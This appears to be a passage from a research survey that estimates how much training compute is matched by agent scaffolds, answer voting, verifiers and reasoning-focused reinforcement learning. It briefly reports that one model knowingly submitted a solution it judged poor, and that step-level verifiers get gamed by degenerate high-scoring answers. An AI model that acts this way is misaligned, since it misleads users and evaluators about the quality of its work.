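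In the strongest cases, the specialized scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Most specialized scaffolds also raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. The effect often depended on the model. On GAIA, a test of general research and tool use, a specialized scaffold improved some models and made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate.

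After adjusting for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. But most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. The specialized scaffolds may also be fitted too closely to their tests, as STeP was. All the gains are measured against one general scaffold, and they would have been larger against a weaker one.

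METR's results show how much that starting point matters. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. Critics suspected that its results were too low because it used its own general scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. In 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, others propose actions and others rate them.

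Neither Claude Code nor Codex was measurably better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Triframe did slightly better than Codex, but the difference was not significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

Some of the failures suggest why. Both products are designed for a person to check in on the work, and GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR also notes that its adaptation of the two products was rough in places, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better with it.

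On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. This is compatible with METR's result because the tasks and the competing scaffolds were different. METR's result also fits its 2024 experiment with GPT-4, in which improving a simple agent brought no significant gain. Once a model has a competent agent loop and the tools it needs, further work on the scaffold seems to add little on METR's tasks.

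The information the loop retains for the model can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that an agent has to learn by playing, without instructions. Its organizers run models in two setups, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

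| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score by 36 to 60 points and lowered the price, since the model could build on its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. One could equally describe the difference as a loss caused by the standard setup, which discards reasoning that the model would otherwise use.

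### Why the newer results have no compute equivalent

Converting any of these improvements into training compute requires knowing how scores rise with training compute when the scaffold stays the same. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records price and accuracy, and its factor of 100 is a saving in the price of running a model, not a gain in training compute. METR tested one model from each of two companies, which is too few to show how scores rise with training compute for either company's models. The ARC-AGI-3 results compare two setups for the same model, and the scores with the adapter are so close to 100% that even good data on how scores rise with compute would give little more than a lower bound on the adapter's value in training compute.

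These tasks also lack the baseline that HumanEval had. A model with no scaffold can't attempt them, so any estimate would have to compare one scaffold with another. Davidson and colleagues suggested such comparisons in 2023 but found little data for them. A usable experiment would run both scaffolds on several models from one family, each with a known amount of training compute and the same further training. Keeping the further training the same is now hard because a company can train a model inside its own scaffold, as Gundlach and colleagues point out for Claude and Claude Code. The measured gain from the scaffold would then include some of the gain from that training.

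## Generating many answers and choosing one

Plain retrying did as well as elaborate scaffolds on HumanEval, so extra attempts help even without a scaffold. In answer selection, a model answers the same question many times independently, and a rule determines which answer to submit. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Best-of-n picks whichever of n answers is rated highest by a verifier, which is a model or program that judges whether an answer is correct. For programming problems, the rule can be to run every candidate on test cases and discard those that fail.

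### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one right answer, and 500 give 99%. Because p varies between questions, the formula has to be applied to each question separately and the results averaged. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model with only 160 million parameters on MATH competition problems, where 0.27% of its attempts were correct. If every problem had had that same chance, 10,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model solved 57%, because its successes were concentrated on some of the problems. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted.

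Researchers estimate this chance by generating a large number of answers, N, and counting the correct ones, c. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of k answers, drawn from the N, that contain at least one correct answer. Substituting c/N for p in the formula gives a result that is too low on average.

Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one right answer "coverage". For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried choosing an answer by voting, by taking the one a reward model scored highest, and by weighting the votes with the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct, or about one more problem. With 10,000 samples, 126 of the problems had a right answer among the samples, and this method chose a right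 answer for 53.

Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions with correct answers to GSM8K word problems and found valid reasoning in 96. This suggests that not all the right answers were flukes, and that a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect. Without such a verifier, a compute-equivalent gain based on coverage would count right answers that nobody could have picked out.

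### Majority voting

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 step-by-step solutions to each question and chose the most common final answer. This method works because correct solutions tend to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. Voting raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution didn't help, which suggests that the model was poor at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

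For voting to work, the right answer must be more common than any single wrong one, but it doesn't need a majority. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% of the time each, the right answer will almost always win with enough votes. If the model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, more votes only make the wrong result more certain, although 20 attempts would almost always include a right answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) confirms that the winner of the vote converges on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows, which explains why voting stops improving after roughly 100 samples in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

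Lifland and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from voting by comparing two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. PaLM took about seven times as much training compute as LaMDA. On ASDiv, PaLM scored 25 points higher than LaMDA when each gave a single answer, and voting raised LaMDA's score by about 9 points. The estimated gain is therefore 7^(9/25), or about double the training compute.

| Test | LaMDA, one answer | LaMDA, vote of 40 | PaLM, one answer | Gain |
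|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (word problems) | 49.0 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 2.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 38.9 | 53.3 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 56.5 | 1.7 |
| ARC, easy part (school science) | 75.3 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 1.5 |
| ARC, harder part | 55.1 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 1.4 |

The same calculation for the seven other tests that Wang and colleagues used gives gains from 1.0 (joining the last letters of words) to 3.0 (a set of multi-step arithmetic problems). These estimates come from two models in different families, and part of PaLM's lead may come from better training data rather than more compute, in which case the estimated gains are too low. They still agree with the factor of 2.1 that Fang and colleagues measured on MMLU with a proper scaling curve.

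A factor of about 2 is a small gain for 40 times the inference compute, but voting requires no training or second model. It needs answers that can be compared, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not directly for essays.

### A verifier trained on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained GPT-3 models to judge solutions to it. They had 7,500 training problems with written solutions and followed three steps:

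1. Fine-tune a model on the solutions, going through them only twice. With more passes, the model's answers became too similar to one another.
2. Have this model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a separate model, the verifier, on the 750,000 labeled solutions to predict whether a solution is correct.

At test time, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. The model and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, together did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the same problems and answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this to a 30-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 26-fold, presumably because the smaller GPT-3 model has 6.7 billion parameters.

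Both models were fine-tuned, so the figure of 26 excludes the benefit of fine-tuning. The larger model had only one attempt, so the figure still includes any gain that a plain vote over the same 100 solutions would have given.

The bound also depends on how little the fine-tuned models improved with size. The 6-billion-parameter model scored about 21% with one answer, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored about 35%. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from such scores that reaching 80% by fine-tuning alone would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. Within six months, Wang and colleagues reported 78.0% for a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's Codex series, using a few worked examples and a vote among its answers. Fine-tuning on 7,500 solutions was evidently a poor way to get a large model to solve math problems, and a better baseline would have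 been harder for the small model to beat.

Cobbe and colleagues found that the verifier didn't help when the training set was small. With the full set, the 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of candidates per problem rose to 400, then got worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the candidates it ranked highest helped, and worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates or the top 30 of 3,200. A small verifier paired with a large model also worked much better than the reverse, which they took as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly crude cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

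### Feedback on every step

A verifier trained on final answers learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems and trained a verifier based on GPT-4 to predict them. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. For example, a solution with ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, scores 0.60.

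On 500 test problems, this step-level verifier picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with about 72% for a verifier trained on final answers. The difference grew with the number of candidate solutions. Lightman and colleagues also tested both verifiers, with 100 candidates per question, on exams published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected.

| Exam | Majority voting | Outcome-level verifier | Step-level verifier |
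|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All questions | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The outcome-level verifier did worse than a simple vote on three of the four exams. It did better overall only because of the competition problems, where the most common answer was usually wrong.

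The survey's estimate of about 8 comes from a separate experiment with smaller models, which OpenAI had pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4. In that experiment, step-level feedback raised the score by about 8 points over outcome-level feedback, which gave 52%. The large outcome-level system scored 72%, so 200 times the compute was worth 20 points:

gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

This is a line through two points, and the verifiers at the two ends were trained on different sets of solutions. The source of the labels matters more. Davidson and colleagues describe them as human judgments, but in the small-scale experiment they came from the large GPT-4-based verifier, because human labels were too expensive. The small verifier therefore learned from a model with 200 times its pretraining compute, and the gain doesn't include that compute. Lightman and colleagues also had two outcome-level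 baselines, one using final answers and the other using the large verifier's overall judgment of each solution. The second worked noticeably better. It is also the fairer comparison, because both verifiers then rely on labels from the large model, but using it makes the gain smaller.

A step-level verifier trained on one model's solutions may not work on another's. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a verifier on OpenAI's 800,000 labels for GPT-4's solutions and used it to choose among solutions by Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-n turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, probably because PaLM 2's solutions looked different from GPT-4's. The team switched to automatic labels, made by continuing from each step many times and recording how often the model reached the right answer.

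### Selecting programs by running them

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem but could submit only ten. AlphaCode first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. Another model then made up new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped programs that produced the same outputs and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. This resembles a vote on how programs behave. Like a vote, it works because correct programs behave alike while faulty ones fail in different ways.

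The survey's figure of about 6 comes from comparing two AlphaCode models, each generating 1,000 programs per problem. The 300-million-parameter model with every enhancement solved 7.5% of the problems, and the 1-billion-parameter model without them solved 6.7%. The larger model used about 6.5 times as much training compute.

In the survey's summary table, this gain appears under "sample selection", but most of the enhancements change how the model is fine-tuned. One, for example, trains the model on both correct and incorrect programs, labeled as such. Scores for the 1-billion-parameter model separate the two kinds of enhancement:

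| Setup | Solved with 1,000 programs per problem | Solved with 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Five changes to fine-tuning and prompts | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| The same, plus grouping by behavior | 12.2% | 28.4% |

With 1,000 programs, grouping contributed nothing, so the factor of 6 comes from better fine-tuning. With a million, grouping provided almost half of the improvement. Every row, including the baseline, includes filtering on the example tests, so the factor of 6 excludes the value of filtering. That value must be large, because without filtering the share of problems solved stayed flat however many programs the model wrote.

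Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much training compute it is worth to generate more programs. The 300-million-parameter model with a million programs per problem beat the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The larger model took just over 100 times as much compute to train, so generating a thousand times as many programs was worth more than a 100-fold increase in training compute. The smaller model uses about a thirtieth as much compute to generate each program, so its million programs took roughly 33 times as much compute as the larger model's thousand. Li and colleagues found that larger models eventually overtake smaller ones when both use the same amount of sampling compute.

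AlphaCode chose its submissions using only information that a human contestant would have. Brown and colleagues' best-known result did not have that restriction. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system with a single attempt solved 43%. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own grading tests, which a programmer facing a new bug would not normally have. The 56% is therefore coverage, the most that any method of choosing among the 250 attempts could achieve.

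### Small models with many attempts

Snell and colleagues tested whether extra attempts can replace training compute by comparing a PaLM 2 model given many attempts at MATH problems with a model about 14 times larger given one. The small model either searched for a solution step by step, keeping the partial solutions that a verifier rated highest, or repeatedly revised its own answer after fine-tuning on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so a verifier or a vote had to choose among the versions.

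The small model did better on easy and intermediate questions, where it already had a reasonable chance of success. On harder questions, the result depended on how much the developer expected to use the model. With light use, the small model could still do better on some hard questions, but with heavy use the larger model was the better choice, because a fixed compute budget had to cover more answers and left the small model fewer extra attempts at each. On the hardest fifth of the questions, extra attempts brought almost no improvement under any method.

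Comparing this pair of models gives a gain of more than 14 on the easier questions and close to 1 on the hardest, so an average over the whole benchmark would mostly reflect its mix of easy and hard questions. The larger model also answered only once, without a verifier or training to revise its answers.

Snell and colleagues found that the best method also depended on difficulty, with revision suited to easy questions and step-by-step search to harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 samples instead of 64. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and left that compute out of the comparison, so a developer would need a way to predict difficulty that uses little compute to achieve the same saving.

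Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, but the larger one almost always did better on programming contests. Within a model family, the curves of coverage against the number of samples had similar shapes but started at different points, so on a given task a smaller model needed a roughly fixed multiple of a larger model's samples to match its coverage. If there were a perfect way to pick the right answer, it would therefore be easy to convert between samples and model size.

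Later work reports much larger ratios. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that a 1-billion-parameter model can beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model can beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The first result does not establish a 405-fold gain in training compute, because the ratio leaves out the compute used to train the step-level verifier that helped the small model, and because the best method changed with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

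### Wrong approvals and the cost of checking

A program that checks formal proofs accepts only valid ones, so a model can keep trying until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that most tasks have only imperfect verifiers, such as unit tests or other language models, which let some wrong answers through. More attempts can't solve this problem. If a model is right with probability p, and a wrong answer passes the check with probability f, the chance that an answer that passes is actually right is

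p / (p + f × (1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With f at 5%, a model that is right 10% of the time reaches an accuracy of 69% by retrying until an answer passes. A weaker model that is right 1% of the time reaches only 17%, however many times it retries, because it produces more wrong answers for every right one, so more of the answers that pass are wrong. This limits how far retrying can help a weak model match a strong one, even with unlimited inference compute.

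Programs that pass a benchmark's tests are often wrong. Li and colleagues examined programs from their 1-billion-parameter model that had passed the tests on several benchmarks, checking one program for each of 50 problems per benchmark. On HumanEval, 30% of these programs were wrong, and on APPS, another set of programming problems, 60% were. They cut the share of wrong programs on their own benchmark from 62% to 4%, mostly by generating about 200 extra tests per problem.

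Another weakness of trained verifiers is that searching harder for a high score also finds more answers that they wrongly rate highly. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step search beat best-of-n with a small budget but often fell behind it with a large one. Some of the highly rated solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers can now label steps automatically or with formal verification tools, but that a trained step-level verifier can still be gamed.

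Checking also takes compute, which is left out when methods are compared at an equal number of samples. A verifier the same size as the model uses about as much compute to read a solution as the model used to write it, so generating and checking 100 solutions takes about as much compute as generating 200 for a vote. In Lightman and colleagues' exam results, counting this compute would probably make little difference to the step-level verifier's lead of 11.6 points, since voting has usually leveled off by 100 samples. The outcome-level verifier's lead of 2.5 points is less certain to hold.

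A verifier that writes out its own reasoning uses more compute, which makes voting more competitive. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one such verifier, which explains its assessment of each step before giving a verdict. If a verifier writes ten tokens for every token in the solution, generating and checking ten candidates takes as much compute as about 120 votes. Verification then has to beat the best accuracy voting can reach, while choosing from only ten candidates. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting where reward models are unreliable or take a lot of compute to run.

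Reasoning models put much of their extra compute into a single long answer, so each additional sample takes more compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on five benchmarks with one answer per question, so it did not test voting or verifiers. Accuracy rose with the compute used per answer and then leveled off, sooner on GSM8K and MATH-500 than on harder tests. In 97% of the models, wrong answers took more compute on average than right ones. Extra attempts are therefore likely to use the most compute on the questions where each attempt is least likely to succeed.

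## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning training improves the model itself, whereas voting and verifiers only choose among its answers. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, and use reinforcement learning to make the chains of thought that reach correct answers more likely. The resulting models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, also write much longer chains of thought than earlier models. Part of their advantage therefore comes from using more compute to answer, and much of the disagreement about the value of reasoning training is about how to count that part.

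### The training loop

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), repeats four steps:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and have the model write several chains of thought, each ending in a final answer.
2. Check the final answers with a program. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
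3. Compare each attempt with the others on the same problem.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

The comparison in the third step is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.6, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute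 for LLMs*, sampled 16 attempts per problem and left such problems out of the update. They also permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to write or grade the reasoning, but the method is limited to tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and programming.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute reasoning training was worth in the first models to use it. It fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for the non-reasoning models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the pretraining compute of the non-reasoning model that the developer presumably started from.

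On a standard sigmoid, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 3. If reasoning training then raises a score from 50% to 75%, the odds rise from 1 to 3, so the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, o1 at its high reasoning setting did as well as the curve predicts for a GPT model with about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for other versions of o1, o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The estimated compute multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens gained four times as much on one of the mathematics sets, a mock AIME competition, as on GPQA Diamond.

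Epoch AI also compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark in its collection to see how general the benefit was. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed more than 5 points. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Neither offers a simple check of the kind used in training, which may explain the small gains. That explanation isn't fully satisfying, because o1 and other reasoning models beat the larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative open-ended answers. The collection may also overstate how general the benefit is, since benchmarks tend to use tasks with verifiable answers.

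The estimates depend heavily on which models share a base model. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If a reasoning model started from a better base model than its assumed counterpart, the estimated gain from reasoning training also includes the gain from the better base. Epoch AI considered the pairing of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative because OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

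A second problem pushes the estimate the other way. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve attributes some of the benefit of those methods to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so an improvement looks equivalent to less compute than it should. Data were also scarce. Epoch AI couldn't fit usable curves for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, had no compute estimates for Gemini, and found no clear reasoning model in the Llama family. All the models in the estimate date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

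### Better training or longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a mode in which it first reasons at length. This let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. The improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking gives the effect of training, and the further improvement from turning the mode on gives the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed roughly equally. Because the two factors multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

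Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the half of the improvement credited to training includes some of the gain from longer thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord reanalyzed the same data to correct for this. For each benchmark, he fitted a trend line to Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, then used the line to estimate its score at Claude 3.5's token count. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5's actual score is the improvement at equal length. The rest of the improvement came from writing up to 30 times as many tokens.

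| Benchmark | Improvement at equal length (points) | Further improvement from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares convert roughly into compute if we assume that points are proportional to the logarithm of pretraining compute. If the total gain on each benchmark were equivalent to 10 times as much pretraining compute, training alone, at equal length, would be equivalent to 1.2 to 2.4 times as much, instead of Epoch AI's 3.2. The mock AIME figure is the least reliable because its trend line runs close to zero, where a straight line fits poorly.

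I would not read the table as showing that training contributed little.

 

Ord accepts that longer chains of thought help because training taught the model to use them. Claude 3.5 would probably have gained far less from writing 30 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of extra inference. The compute-equivalent gain excludes inference cost by definition, so a figure of about 10 for the whole package is legitimate if the increase in cost per answer is reported alongside it. Ord's smaller figures are the relevant ones for comparing two models at the same cost per answer.

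### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord also asked how quickly performance rises with more reinforcement learning compute. The main evidence is two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which show AIME scores over a roughly 100-fold range of compute. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so climbing from 20% to 80% would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute (about 4,000 times if the 33-point gain is used exactly). In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which fits the larger estimate.

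Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, using other researchers' estimate that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, matching the same gain would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. By that reasoning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is equivalent to only about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning was still an efficient way to improve the first reasoning models, because it began as a tiny share of their total training compute.

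Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the factor of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

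The reply also argues that longer thinking doesn't stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by less, a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models that account for some of the trend. This is a good answer to the worry that reasoning will stay expensive, but it doesn't affect the split between training and longer thinking, which compares models at a single point in time.

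Khatri and colleagues provide much better data on the slope. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, and fitted this curve to its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

share of the possible improvement achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the reinforcement learning compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B sets the curve's steepness. The possible improvement is the distance from the starting score to a ceiling, which is also fitted. For the paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling was a success rate of 61%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

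With B at about 2, as in their 16,000-hour runs, going from 20% to 80% of the possible improvement takes only 4 times the compute. This is compatible with Ord's figure of 10,000, because Ord's 20% and 80% are test scores, and a model with a ceiling of 61% would never score 80% on these problems however long its developer trained it. But a single exchange rate can't hold along the whole curve, because more reinforcement learning raises scores a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near the ceiling.

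In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer chains of thought also raised it but slowed early progress. Many other popular refinements mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

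Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range of sizes, training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the error rate falls as a power of the reinforcement learning compute:

error rate ∝ C^(−k), with k = 0.135 / (1 + 13.1 / billions of parameters)

For the 7-billion-parameter base model, k is about 0.047, so ten times the compute removes about 10% of the errors. For the 72-billion-parameter base model, k is about 0.114, so ten times the compute removes about 23%. If the law held that far, halving the error rate would take about 430 times the compute for the larger model and about 2.5 million times for the smaller one. These returns look much closer to Ord's than to those in the middle of the ScaleRL curve.

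Neither experiment yields a pretraining equivalent. Khatri and colleagues leave the relation to pretraining compute for future work. Tan and colleagues tested a suitable set of models, but they report the baseline scores needed for the conversion, those from before reinforcement learning, only in charts. Their results do show that the gain can be narrow. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, barely changed scores on programming and science, and lowered larger models' scores on logic puzzles. The compute-equivalent gain on the non-mathematics tasks must therefore be about 1 or less.

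### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in one experiment

A proper estimate needs a controlled experiment that varies pretraining compute, applies the same further training to every model, and measures each one before and after. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, comes close to this with models that read and write only chess moves. The team pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, at 11 compute budgets from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It then fine-tuned models on puzzles with written-out reasoning, in which a model lists possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning to 36 of them. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right.

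A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Both patterns also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points during its pretraining.

The study doesn't report a compute-equivalent gain, but its fitted curves allow a rough estimate. They predict the score that a model with a given pretraining loss would reach after reinforcement learning, and the lower loss at which a model with fine-tuning alone would reach the same score. The difference between the two losses can then be converted into compute. In the chess models, the loss can't fall below about 0.412, and with compute-optimal training the excess over that floor is proportional to compute^(−0.25). The table applies this method to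 three illustrative losses, using scores on puzzles of medium difficulty.

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain from 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL | Gain from 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 3.4 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 23 | no meaningful value |

In the last row, the unenhanced model would need a loss of 0.414, which is within the margin of error of the floor, so no realistic amount of pretraining would get it there. The gain also rises as the starting model improves, whereas the gains from instruction tuning and retrieval on MMLU mostly shrank with scale. As loss approaches its floor, each further reduction takes more pretraining compute, so any other method that raises the score is equivalent to a larger amount of compute.

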